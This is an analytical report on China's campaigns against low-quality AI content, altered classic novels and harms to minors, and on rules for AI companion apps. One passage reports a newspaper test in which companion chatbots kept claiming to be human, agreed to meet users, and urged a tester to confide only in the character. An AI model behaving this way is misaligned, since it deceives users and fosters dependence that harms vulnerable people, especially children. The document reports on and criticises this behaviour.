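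Content made in bulk can have a very small human audience. Deezer, a French music streaming service, reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated songs made up 34% of the tracks it received each day but only about 0.5% of listening. Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays fraudulent, meaning that bots had played the songs to generate royalties.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The billions of views Kapwing counted suggest that many people watch low-grade AI content anyway, knowingly or not. None of these counts covers Chinese platforms as a whole, and apart from Kapwing's, they mostly measure how much content AI made rather than how much of it is bad.

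### Does swill spoil later AI models?

Zhong Qi, a sociologist at the Zhejiang Academy of Social Sciences, told Zhejiang Daily that low-quality content will very probably end up in the training data of the next generation of models. He called the result a vicious circle of "swill feeding swill". The newspaper gives no evidence of such a circle, but researchers have studied the possibility for several years.

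The main support is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each round, and by the ninth round a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

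Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. If one document in 1,000 concerns some obscure subject, and a model generates 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none of them concerns the subject is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor has no data on the subject and can't reproduce it, so the loss is permanent. Other subjects drop out in later rounds.

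However, this depends on throwing away the original data each time. When the same researchers kept 10% of it, the decline was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when new data replace the old and when they are added to it. It used a simple mathematical model in which every generation contributes the same amount of data. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the old data stay in the pool, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level. Experiments with text, images and molecules fitted this pattern. The web is more like the second case, since old pages mostly remain when new ones appear.

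Zhong also worries about quality, and there the evidence supports him more. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues further trained language models on Twitter posts, comparing short, highly popular posts with longer, less popular ones. As the share of short, popular posts rose from 0 to 100%, one model's score on a scientific reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. The posts were not a sample of AI-made text, but the damage seems to have come from the kind of writing that attracts traffic, which swill producers imitate.

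Developers filter their training data heavily, though. Carefully made synthetic text can even help. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on such text, with good results. AI models have also improved a great deal since AI-made articles reached half of Graphite's sample. Chinese web data already had problems before swill. OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025), a machine-written summary, describes research by Tsinghua University, Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University that found adult, gambling and spam content in the Chinese data behind models such as GPT-4o. Swill probably makes training data more expensive to clean and could hurt developers who clean it badly, but the evidence doesn't show that models will inevitably keep getting worse.

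### The case for removal

A better argument for removing swill is that it crowds out other work, as Lu Haitao (2026) writes in *治理数字泔水，做减法也要做加法*, a comment piece for Zhejiang Daily. An ordinary creator has to research, write a script, film and edit. A swill producer has almost no cost per item, posts day and night, and competes for the same recommendations. Some producers also take apart a creator's work, reword it with AI and distribute the result in bulk, so the creator competes with copies of it.

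The copying is clearly unfair. The broader claim needs evidence that people spend less time on good work, which upload counts can't provide. A third of Deezer's new songs drew almost none of its listeners. The microdrama figures are ambiguous too. If 430,000 is thirteen times the previous year's number, there were about 33,000 that year. AI made over 90% of the 2026 series, so people made up to 43,000 without it in only eight months. The number of human-made microdramas may therefore not have fallen, although their share of the audience, on which their makers' income depends, could have.

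Platforms have their own reasons to act against swill, though supporters of removal also argue that they won't unless forced, because they profit from traffic. Users who see only rubbish may leave, and platforms could keep the revenue they pay to swill accounts or pay it to someone better. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a priority for the year, as Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported, and promised to support good AI content. In China, Douyin published rules on "malicious marketing accounts" and introduced a health score for accounts, but it did so during a state campaign, so it's hard to know what it would have done otherwise. Mohan faced no such campaign, but his blog post about priorities is weak evidence of what YouTube removed.

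Even if the state should step in, deletion may not be the best tool. Deleting an article stops people from finding or copying it, which lowering its rank doesn't do. But a platform has to judge every item it deletes and sometimes handle an appeal, while the producer can replace the item with almost no effort. Taking away the revenue would hurt the couple with 5,000 accounts much more. It would also do less harm when the platform is wrong, because people could still read the author's work.

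If a platform paid nothing to accounts that earn less than, say, 1,000 yuan a year, it might wipe out the couple's income without having to judge quality, but it would also take money from the small creators whom Lu wants to protect. Lu proposes that algorithms recognise human work and give it more exposure, which would avoid that problem but depends on reliable detection. *From degradation to empowerment* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese psychology review, recommends "nudges", which steer people by changing how a platform presents choices, without forbidding anything. The argument is theoretical, and someone would still have to test whether nudges work on a producer who automates everything.

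The broadcasting regulator combined several of these methods in December. Besides the removals, it told platforms to limit how often low-quality microdramas appear in trending lists, search results and recommendations, to stop paying people to watch, and to remind viewers to take breaks. Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent, called this an unprecedented intervention in how the industry attracts users. The combination seems more promising than deletion alone because it also addresses the reasons for making formulaic series.

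All these measures except a flat payment rule need a workable definition of swill. Zhao and Liu would score content for "cognitive health", based on how diverse its information is, how credible its sources are and how far it encourages critical thinking. That might suit a news article, but a love song or a cat video would score badly on all three, and neither needs removing. A definition based on behaviour is more practical. It would cover large numbers of near-identical items posted from accounts run by the same person or group. This would miss a lone creator who posts one bad video a day, but it would include the YouTube network that New Geopolitics found, and moderators with different politics could mostly agree on how to apply it.

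### What "wrong values" meant in September 2025

The CAC's earlier campaigns suggest what happens when moderators have to judge values. In December 2023 the CAC targeted "incorrect concepts" in short videos. China Media Project's *Policing Pessimism and Everything Else* (2023) criticized this category as the work of a system that keeps clarifying its rules until nothing is clear. The best-documented test began on 22 September 2025, when the CAC launched a two-month campaign against content that stirs up antagonism and violence or amplifies pessimism.

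Within a week, platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*. One, known as Fangzhang, had bullied other bloggers, and platforms in many countries would have banned him for it. The other three bans are harder to explain by any rule a user could have followed. Hu Chenfeng had divided consumers into "Apple people" and "Android people" and advised the young to choose a city with a Sam's Club and an Apple Store. Critics accused the education consultant Zhang Xuefeng of spreading anxiety and treating study only as a route to a job. Lan Zhanfei made travel videos that critics found hedonistic.

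An online commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV extended the standard to ordinary comments. It treated "stay single and childless for peace of mind", written under a post about a family quarrel, as incitement of extreme group antagonism. A few weeks before the campaign, platforms had removed several bloggers who showed their "lying-flat" lives, with odd jobs and few possessions. One, known as "Xiao A is online", slept in internet cafes and cheap hostels and ate one takeaway meal a day. His fans said he was often cheerful and took no donations. Douyin and Bilibili told the public only that such creators had committed "content violations".

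One argument for the campaign resembles the argument against swill. CCTV objected to people "selling" antagonism and negative feelings, and some of the influencers made money from people's worries. Zhang, for example, sold a 17,999-yuan package (about $2,500) to parents who wanted their children to get into good universities. But that argument doesn't apply to a comment about staying single that someone posts for free. Simon Luo, a public policy scholar in Singapore, told the BBC that the campaign could backfire because the gloom came from real economic problems. Official youth unemployment had reached 18.9% that August.

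The comparison with swill is limited because those people had large audiences and views of their own, while article farms have no views to suppress. The CAC has also not named any account that it punished under the swill heading for wrong values alone. People who use AI to help write something they mean are more at risk, because a moderator can now class an unwelcome opinion as low-grade machine output, and the owner of a small account has little chance of contesting that in public.

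In 2024, Costigan suggested in *The trashified internet meets AI-generated content* that clearing out AI rubbish could be one good use of a highly problematic system of speech control. That seems fair for the bulk articles. The CAC could remove them without relying on the words about values, because the February wording already covers thousands of empty, near-identical posts, whatever opinions they contain.

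## Altered versions of classic works

The four accounts under the swill heading had altered novels including *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, according to Xinhuanet. The Chinese word for this is 魔改, from 魔, "demon" or "magic", and 改, "alter".

In GMT8 Press's translation, the CAC objects to people using AI to add vulgar or violent material to classic books, films and television series, mock a work's meaning, or subvert its main characters. It also objects to distorting traditional culture, historical figures and stories from history. The CAC doesn't define a classic or make clear whether a video must have several of these faults or only one. If one is enough, the objection to subverting main characters covers a lot of ordinary comedy.

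### The four novels

Most of the argument concerns four books:

- *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* (三国演义) follows the warlords who fought over China as the Han dynasty collapsed, around AD 200.
- *Water Margin* (水浒传) is about 108 outlaws, many of them driven to crime by corrupt officials.
- *Journey to the West* (西游记) sends a Buddhist monk to India to fetch scriptures, with the Monkey King as his bodyguard.
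- *Dream of the Red Chamber* (红楼梦) describes the decline of a great family and the doomed love between its heir and his frail cousin, the poet Lin Daiyu.

CCTV adapted each of China's four great classical novels into a television series between 1986 and 1998. Many Chinese adults picture the characters as the actors who played them, and the AI videos usually copy those actors' faces.

### The broadcasting regulator's drive

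In December 2024, well before the CAC's campaign, the National Radio and Television Administration told platforms to set up specific, workable procedures for reviewing altered classics. The Korea Times' *China stamps out tech misuse to preserve national literature and ideology* (2024) described the clips as made largely for laughs and reported the official view that they could endanger the country's leading ideology.

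The administration began a month-long national drive on 1 January 2026 and made the work permanent from 1 February. According to CGTN (2025), the drive covers AI-altered videos based on television adaptations of the four novels, on historical and revolutionary dramas, and on portrayals of heroes and role models. It also covers grotesque remakes of children's cartoons.

The CAC's remit is wider because it regulates all kinds of online content. For example, a chatbot-written story in which Lin Daiyu runs a gambling den would fall under the CAC's heading but not the broadcasting regulator's drive, because it involves no video or television series. A video that puts the actress from the 1987 series in the gambling den would fall under both.

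Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalized over 100 accounts in the first month, and had removed nearly 29,000 videos by 31 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). If that total includes January, they removed about 3,000 videos a month in February and March. They removed far more in September, nearly 13,000, and penalized just over 30 accounts, according to 李 (2026), in *9月清理“AI魔改”违规视频近1.3万条 处置违规账号30余个*. In October, they removed over 11,000 videos and again penalized just over 30 accounts, according to 李 (2026), in *持续整治“AI魔改” 10月清理违规视频1.1万余条*.

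The number of videos removed each month roughly quadrupled between spring and autumn, and it's hard to tell why. People may have made more of these videos as the tools improved, or platforms may have got better at finding them. The autumn figures come from "some major platforms", which the reports don't name, and the group may have changed. In September platforms removed about 400 videos for every account they penalized, so in most cases they probably delete the video and leave the account alone.

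Weixin, the mainland Chinese version of WeChat, publishes its own monthly count of the altered videos it removes. By 9 October it had removed more than 26,000 that year, or about 2,900 a month, according to 快科技's *别让AI糟蹋了四大名著 微信下架2.6万余条AI魔改视频* (2026). Recent counts were below that average, with 2,633 items in its notice for August, 2,247 in September and 1,735 in its notice for November. Weixin says it removed the videos on the broadcasting regulator's instructions. But the CAC's campaign was also running in the summer, and the published figures do not rule out that both regulators counted the same videos.

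### What the platforms published

Weixin has come closest to publishing criteria. Its September notice describes three kinds of video it took down, the same three as in its August notice. The first twists the spirit of a classic, overturns its characters or "maliciously deconstructs" mainstream consensus. The second distorts history or insults heroes, and the third turns cartoon characters that children know into something frightening.

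The reference to mainstream consensus in Weixin's notice goes beyond the CAC's text, because a video can be respectful of a novel and still go against majority opinion. The notice also doesn't describe any individual video, so creators can't tell from it how much alteration is too much.

Bilibili, a video site popular with young people, gave a vaguer response when users complained in December 2026 about revealing AI videos of the main female characters from the 1987 *Red Chamber* series. Its customer service said the site rechecks videos it has already approved and handles violations under its community rules, according to 包头日报's *87版红楼梦角色遭AI低俗二创，哔哩哔哩回应将处理* (2026). The reply didn't explain what makes an altered classic a violation, which would matter more for a joke than for lewd pictures with real actresses' faces.

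中新经纬's *AI魔改《三国演义》《水浒传》等内容被处置* (2026) reproduces the broadcasting regulator's list of cases, which was published on 28 November. Tencent had acted on altered versions of *Three Kingdoms* and *Water Margin*, and Xiaohongshu and iQiyi on *Red Chamber*. The regulator gave partly blanked account names for pirated shows, but neither account names nor plots for the altered classics.

### Where adaptation ends

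Officials and state media insist that they do not oppose adaptation itself. They judge a new version by whether it respects the spirit of the original, a test that works well for extreme cases. *“AI魔改”红线不能踩* (Huo, 2026), a full-page feature in the overseas edition of People's Daily, includes a column criticizing videos in which the *Red Chamber* heroines become prostitutes and a doctor operates on the general Guan Yu with a chainsaw. Few people would defend the first, but the second is less clear because the classics are gruesome too. In *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the same doctor cuts open Guan Yu's arm and scrapes the bone while the general plays a board game, and *Water Margin* has an inn that serves human flesh.

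The test works less well on milder videos. In *AI魔改经典名著，在挖谁的根？*, an article for China Economic Weekly, Wang (2026) objects to one in which Lin Daiyu leads troops to storm a city. This overturns a main character, because the Daiyu of the novel is sickly and spends much of her time on poetry. But the video isn't vulgar, and it is funny only to people who know how frail she is. It's hard to see what meaning it damages, unless all comic reversals count as damage.

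In *“魔改”泛滥，用顶尖算力制造文化垃圾？*, Yu (2026) complains about a video in which the monk from *Journey to the West* rides a motorcycle into the sky. Yu's main complaint is that such videos express nothing and waste a minute of the viewer's time, which is an objection to digital swill. One can also object that the video changes the story's meaning. The monk has to travel overland because the hardship is the point of the journey, and a flying motorcycle removes it.

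Huo praises a video in which the Monkey King and several of the novel's demons record rock songs in a studio. Rock music is as anachronistic as the monk's motorcycle, so anachronism can't be what makes a video a distortion. Huo considers the video inventive but loyal to the original. That may be right, but it is a literary critic's judgement, and platforms were removing more than 400 videos a day in September.

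In one of the more faithful alterations, fans have used AI to give the characters in the 1994 *Three Kingdoms* series armour and clothes that better fit the period. The People's Daily columnist admires the result. Neither regulator is likely to object, although this changes far more of the original than redubbing a single line does.

None of the videos that Huo praises or condemns is political. A political parody might show the outlaws of *Water Margin* confronting a present-day county official who takes bribes. The columnist says that the novel cares about people at the bottom of society and that *Journey to the West* celebrates rebellion, so by that standard the parody would be loyal to its source. Weixin could still remove it for deconstructing mainstream consensus, and probably would.

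The accepted meaning of a classic can also change with politics. In 1975, remarks by Mao Zedong set off a national campaign that condemned Song Jiang, the leader of the outlaws in *Water Margin*, for surrendering to the emperor. A moderator applying the spirit of the novel as officials described it that year would remove different videos than a moderator would today.

### The official argument

The argument for removing altered videos is that these novels carry the nation's core values, and people who laugh at the books will gradually stop believing in those values. 央视新闻's *持续整治“AI魔改”，9月清理违规视频近13000条* (2026), a report by CCTV's news service, presents roughly this argument. It also gives the broadcasting regulator's view that altered videos confuse people about real history and weaken their cultural identity.

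The next premise is that the videos add nothing to make up for this. He Tianping, who teaches media studies at Renmin University, told CCTV that their makers ignore the logic of the original works and invent meanings for them, and that there may be a commercial motive behind the fun. His examples include Zhuge Liang, the strategist in *Three Kingdoms*, selling goods on a livestream.

The argument depends on how the videos affect children. Adults who have read the books know that the videos are jokes, but many children have not read them and first meet Lin Daiyu or Guan Yu in an altered version. Wang argues that these children will still remember the silly pictures when they eventually read the novel.

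The evidence for this is thin. Huo interviewed a father in Shaanxi, surnamed Han, whose ten-year-old son had seen the warlord Cao Cao fire a Gatling gun at his rival Liu Bei and sometimes believes such scenes. The same father appears in a China Daily article, *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026). It's quite plausible that many children see the altered version first, but that doesn't show that it does lasting harm. The standard fifth-grade Chinese textbook has for some years included a passage from each of the four novels, so a ten-year-old will soon read parts of the originals at school. The People's Daily columnist, who was born in the 1980s, fondly remembers watching the CCTV series as a child, and those were also adaptations.

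The realism of the new videos is a better reason for concern. Han said that it was obvious where older spoofs had been spliced together, while the new ones look so natural that he can understand why people are fooled. This is at least as good a reason to label the videos clearly, or keep them out of children's feeds, as it is to delete them.

### Novels that were themselves retellings

Some Chinese internet users object that *Three Kingdoms* and *Water Margin* went through a long period of popular retelling before anyone wrote them down, so AI versions may just be the next step. Wang quotes this objection to reject it, but the history of the two novels supports it.

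*Journey to the West* is the clearest example of a classic that is itself an altered version. The real monk, Xuanzang, was a formidable scholar who travelled to India in the seventh century. Storytellers later gave him a monkey companion. By the sixteenth century the monkey was the hero, and the monk had become a timid man who weeps easily and trusts the wrong people. The novel overturned its main character and distorted a historical figure, both of which the CAC now lists as abuses. *Red Chamber* is largely one writer's invention, but other authors soon wrote sequels that brought Lin Daiyu back from the dead.

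In *A Chinese Odyssey*, a 1995 Hong Kong comedy, the Monkey King is reborn as a bandit and falls in love, while the monk talks so much that his companions can't stand him. Mainland audiences were slow to take to the film, but many now regard it as a classic in its own right. The CAC's wording would fit the film well if it had been made with AI.

Wang replies that the older adapters understood and respected the works they changed. The makers of the 1987 *Red Chamber*, for instance, spent years on the script. CCTV's report adds that good reworkings have won over audiences and lasted. The argument has some merit, because storytellers who bored the crowd could lose their living, while someone with a video generator can post many bad jokes and lose almost nothing.

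But nobody knows in advance which versions will last, and a video that a platform deletes within days has no chance to. Storytellers also worked for money and liked sensational material. The reply supports limits on bulk posting more than a rule about how characters may behave. In *名著不容短视频任意魔改*, a comment piece that supports the removals, Sun (2026) asks platforms to leave room for human judgement on borderline works and to avoid harming ordinary creative ones. That would be an improvement, provided the reviewers had a narrower standard than the spirit of a book.

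### Copyright and the actors' faces

An altered version of a classic could be unlawful even if its creator respects the spirit of the original. Anyone may adapt the novels without paying, since Chinese copyright normally ends 50 years after the author's death and these authors died centuries ago. However, Zhu Ge, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told Huo that an author's right to protect a work from distortion never expires. It's less clear who would sue. Zhu suggested that a public body might have to bring the claim when a text belongs to everyone, and said that the rules need more work.

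China protects audiovisual works for 50 years from publication, so the 1987 television series *Red Chamber* should stay in copyright until the end of 2037 and the 1994 series *Three Kingdoms* until the end of 2044. Zhu thinks using original footage without permission infringes copyright however short the clip, even if the owner loses no money. The exceptions are narrow, and the typical one is a film review that quotes a scene. Pei Yue, a lawyer quoted by Cao, considers the risk low for limited, non-commercial excerpts in commentary or teaching.

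This makes the admired armour video legally doubtful if the fans had no licence. A joke that a model generates from scratch may be safer because it might not copy any footage, but the series' costumes and make-up could still be protected. Companies that supply the tools run a risk too. In December 2024 a court in Changsha ordered a platform to pay 800,000 yuan (about $110,000) for offering an AI editing service with clips from the drama *Joy of Life*. The streaming service Mango TV instead gives creators licensed material and its own AI tools.

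The actors' rights in their likeness are separate from the copyright in the series, so the copyright owner's permission may not be enough. Zhu said that a video may infringe the actors' rights if it exploits an actor's fame or makes the role ugly. Chen Xiaoxu, who played Lin Daiyu in 1987, died in 2007, so her close relatives would have to bring any claim over her likeness. An actor might also object to a flattering video that neither regulator would act against.

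## Harm to children, and violent or sexual content

AI-altered classics may confuse children about figures such as Cao Cao, but other AI content can do them more serious harm. The CAC covered this content under three headings in stage two of the campaign: violent and vulgar content, harm to minors, and illegal AI apps. The headings don't separate material that is criminal no matter who sees it from lawful entertainment that the authorities only want to keep away from minors.

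### What is illegal for everyone

In GMT8 Press's translation, the heading on minors starts with online bullying and AI content that harms or ridicules children. A humiliating fake video of a classmate would be an example. It is illegal whoever posts it, because China's Minors Protection Law forbids anyone to insult, defame or threaten a minor online or maliciously damage a minor's image. The law is harder to apply when the child in the video is invented, since no real child has been bullied.

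The CAC also objects to AI images of minors who are pregnant, fighting or otherwise acting out of keeping with their age. If the content is obscene, the law bans making, sharing or possessing it. The law's phrase, obscene material "concerning minors", seems broad enough to include an AI-generated child. But a clip of a pregnant schoolgirl need not be sexual, and in that case the CAC objects that it spreads the wrong values. A health lesson on teenage pregnancy could use a similar picture, and the translated text has no exception for such lessons.

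In Chinese, cartoons that look made for children but contain cruelty are called 毒动画 ("toxic cartoons") or 邪典 ("cult" videos, which GMT8 Press translates as "heresy"). Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told the state radio channel Voice of China that their makers present them as early education to get past parents. The disguise is the main problem, since adults can usually watch gory cartoons lawfully. Chinese law does ban content that "promotes" violence, whatever the viewer's age, but the line between promoting violence and showing it is unclear.

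The last group is services such as sexual chat and "one-click undressing", which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. China bans obscene material for adults too, so checking users' ages would not make an explicit service legal. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, and both appealed. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reported that police in Jinhua, Zhejiang, detained eight suspects over AI-made pornography. A longtime fan of Chinese comics had told them about accounts that offered obscene images as a "customized" service.

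Adults in China may use AI for romantic role-play, such as with an AI boyfriend, as long as it isn't obscene. Since 15 July 2026, companies may not provide this service to anyone under 18.

### Three sets of rules

The oldest of the three is the State Council's *未成年人网络保护条例* (2023), the regulations on protecting minors online, which took effect in January 2024. Officials explained them at a briefing that the Zhengzhou city government (郑州市人民政府) republished. Platforms must keep content that may harm minors out of pop-ups, trending lists and the first screen of the home page. They must also offer a restricted "minor mode", change features that could addict children, limit children's spending by age, and run systems to detect and stop bullying.

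The regulations left a lot of room for argument about what "may harm" a child. Eight departments tried to settle this with classification measures that took effect on 1 March 2026. Chen's *The CAC Introduces New Online Safety Rules For The Protection Of Minors* lists four classes: content that may lead children to copy bad behaviour, content that may damage their values, misuse of their images, and misuse of their personal information. The definition excludes anything already illegal. Huanqiu's *为未成年人筑牢网络安全屏障* (2026) gives examples, including sexual innuendo, flaunting wealth, the idea that studying is useless, and mocking minors to attract attention.

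Anyone who publishes such content must put a prominent warning before it and must not include it in products made for children. According to Chen, recommendation systems and generative AI services must not show it to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification measures for online information* refers to "users" instead of minors, but Chen's version makes more sense because adults may lawfully see the material.

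Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Huanqiu that the more detailed categories would help platforms, parents and schools judge cases they used to be unsure about. That is probably true of a child influencer's staged videos, but less true of "distorted aesthetics", another of the examples. The duty also poses a practical problem, because a platform can't hide something from minors alone unless it knows which users are minors.

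The CAC and four other government bodies dealt with that more directly in their measures on human-like AI services, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or study tools unless these do the same.

Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer any other human-like service to a child under 14. They must take "effective measures" to identify minors, then switch them to minor mode or take other steps that national rules allow, and they must provide a way to appeal. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and cap spending.

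Some duties apply whatever the user's age. Providers must make clear that users are talking to an AI and give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. They may not flatter users into dependence at the expense of their real relationships. If a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check an app's safety assessment and filing before listing it.

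The fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a serious violation, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. One companion app charges 25 yuan a month, so 4,000 monthly subscriptions would cover a 100,000 yuan fine. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or shut down the service, which should worry a company much more than the fines.

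In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticize the measures for defining key concepts loosely and leaving it unclear who is responsible. They also want the law to consider a user's mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable. This seems fair, since the measures allow a severely depressed 19-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with only the general safeguards but prohibit a mentally healthy 17-year-old from having one.

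### The September cases

On 2 September the CAC published examples under all three headings, again with the names partly blanked out. According to Xinhuanet, four accounts had posted violent, vulgar or frightening AI images in bulk. Four others had harmed minors' interests by showing children pregnant or fighting, producing toxic cartoons and videos of child abuse, or making fun of children's images. The CAC did not say which account had done what.

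It also named four sites or apps that hosted AI agents (chat characters) whose cover pictures, profiles or dialogue contained obscene material or other content harmful to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes these cases in English. Operators that refused to fix the problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but the CAC didn't disclose which penalty any of the four received.

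Users create the characters on many companion apps, so a user may have chosen a sexual cover picture, whereas the company's model wrote the sexual dialogue. The CAC treated both as failings of the service. The company can check a cover before publishing it, but dialogue is harder to check because the model writes it anew for each user, and a harmless profile can still lead to an explicit conversation. None of the CAC's published examples was an undressing app, although the April notice mentions such apps.

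### The other four-month campaign

In July 2026 the CAC started a second four-month campaign, which is easy to confuse with this one. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* describes the second campaign but doesn't name it. CCTV News gives the name as 清朗·未成年人网络保护 ("Clear and Bright: protecting minors online"). The report appeared on 20 July, so the two campaigns overlapped for about six weeks, and the second was due to run until around mid-November.

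The July campaign covers many problems unrelated to AI, including strangers who coax private photographs out of children, e-cigarette sales in coded language, and the promotion of child influencers. Its AI-related targets include toxic cartoons, mass-produced shocking microdramas, and companion characters that talk suggestively. The CAC also targets merchants who offer AI face-swapping and teach children to get past face recognition, which suggests that it expects attempts to evade age checks.

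The campaign's second stage limits how long and how often accounts may show children on camera. Chen Qiang, of a Beijing legal aid centre for young people, told Voice of China that no rule specifies how many appearances are too many.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The evidence that undressing apps cause harm is good, because the fake picture is itself an injury to the person in it. A long-term study isn't needed to show that a 14-year-old is harmed when classmates pass such a picture around. Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and about 13% knew a victim. These figures are American and self-reported, and China's could be higher or lower.

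The evidence on low-grade content is much weaker. The youth clinic of a mental health centre attached to Zhejiang University estimated to Zhejiang Daily that digital swill had affected at least two in every 30 young patients. Sun Jijun, a deputy head of department there, described teenagers who read stories about effortless success, came to expect the same, and then couldn't face school after failing exams.

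Two in 30 is about 7%, but we can learn little from that without a comparison group. If 7% of healthy teenagers are just as absorbed in the same stories, the stories may have nothing to do with the illness. A teenager who already avoids school also has more time to read. The estimate doesn't cover toxic cartoons or sexual chat, so it can't support the rules on those.

*AI Technology Panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The survey covered AI in general, and companion apps designed to hold a user's affection could be more harmful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the software harmed every heavy user who is unhappy.

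The best experiment on chatbots and loneliness involved adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

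Tencent Research Institute surveyed 2,903 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 40. When they had a thought they found hard to share, 56% said they would confide in an AI and 14.4% in a person. This makes it plausible that teenagers also use AI heavily for emotional support, but the survey included no one under 18 and did not measure harm.

There is even less evidence that toxic cartoons harm children. Wu's account of how the cartoons reach small children is convincing, and few parents would want to wait for experimental evidence before keeping torture scenes away from toddlers. Removing such videos from children's feeds barely affects adults, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Banning AI companions for every 17-year-old takes away something many of them value, so it needs stronger evidence than it has.

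### Can the apps tell who is a child?

Shortly before the new measures, Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten companion apps for *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026). All ten had a minor mode, but only two verified users' ages, and none fully blocked intimate role-play in that mode. One character accepted the role of father and told the tester to confide only in him. When the tester expressed extreme distress, only one app displayed a helpline. Several characters kept pretending to be human, and some agreed to meet.

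Some companies tightened their controls when the measures took effect. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026) found an app that now admits only verified adults. Another, Zhumengdao, limits minors to 40 minutes a day and 200 yuan a month. A third displayed a warning when the reporter claimed to be 13, but the reporter could close it and keep chatting.

A month later, Beijing News tested eight apps for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). Six let the user dismiss the minor-mode prompt and use the adult version. Two required an identity number but no face scan. The newspapers tested different sets of apps, so the results can't show whether the industry improved over the summer, but most of the apps tested in August weren't identifying minors effectively.

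Zhou Qi, a final-year middle school pupil, told Beijing News about having four accounts on one app, three of them in adult mode under the identity numbers of both parents and a sister. Zhou, whose parents didn't know, had used the app for two years and nine months, for two to three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and admitted to being emotionally dependent on it.

A face scan would probably have stopped Zhou. But it would also require every adult who wants a romantic chat to give their face scan and name to a company that stores their most private conversations, and a leak could ruin people. China's national online identity service, launched in July 2025, partly addresses this by confirming who someone is without giving the app their name or number. The company then knows less about its users, but some will be uneasy about having a government system between them and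 the app.

Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told Beijing Daily that a few children will always get around identity checks. He suggested that apps look for accounts active mainly after school and in the holidays, and require a face scan only when they suspect the user is a child. Most adults would then avoid the scan. But many teachers and students over 18 keep the same hours, and the app would have to study everyone's habits to find the children.

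Identifying users as minors can also hurt the children it is meant to protect. One young user told Beijing Daily that the characters they had talked to for a long time disappeared from their page after they registered as under 18. For a child as attached as Zhou, that could be a painful loss. The measures require providers to give notice before closing a whole service, but contain no similar rule for a child who loses a companion this way.

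### What broad filters cost

Adult users complain that their AI characters have become cold and dull. Some told Beijing News that the characters now answer with silence or endless questions, and that a decent conversation costs more. People in the industry blamed both the strain of complying with the rules and an unhealthy business model that predated them. The business model deserves a good share of the blame, because Zhou noticed the decline in the second half of 2025, well before the measures existed. One app prompted the reporter to spend virtual money three times within 11 exchanges, even in its minor mode.

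Filters can also block things that young people need. A crude filter could stop a 15-year-old from getting medical information about pregnancy or sex, or remove a video that warns against school violence. Under the rules, lawful content can stay up with a warning, and most study tools fall outside the companion measures. But platforms still have a reason to block too much, because doing so usually risks only a complaint, while letting too much through risks a penalty.

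Defenders of the measures see some loss of realism as intended. Chen Liang, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, said in a report on Xinhuanet that the measures push companies away from total immersion and towards healthier products with limits. Xin Yanyan, in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. In her account, the American states mostly leave the relationship to the user and intervene over suicide and self-harm, while China also builds social values into the design. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because California also requires special protections for users a company knows are minors.

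Shielding a 12-year-old from an app that sells affection doesn't depend on the state's view of good values. Making minor mode the default, as Wu suggests, would do much to protect children. Anyone could then use the restricted version without showing identification, and only people who wanted the romantic characters would have to prove their age. Adults would still give up some privacy, but only to use the part of the service that the law forbids to children.

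## Impersonation of real people and accounts run by software

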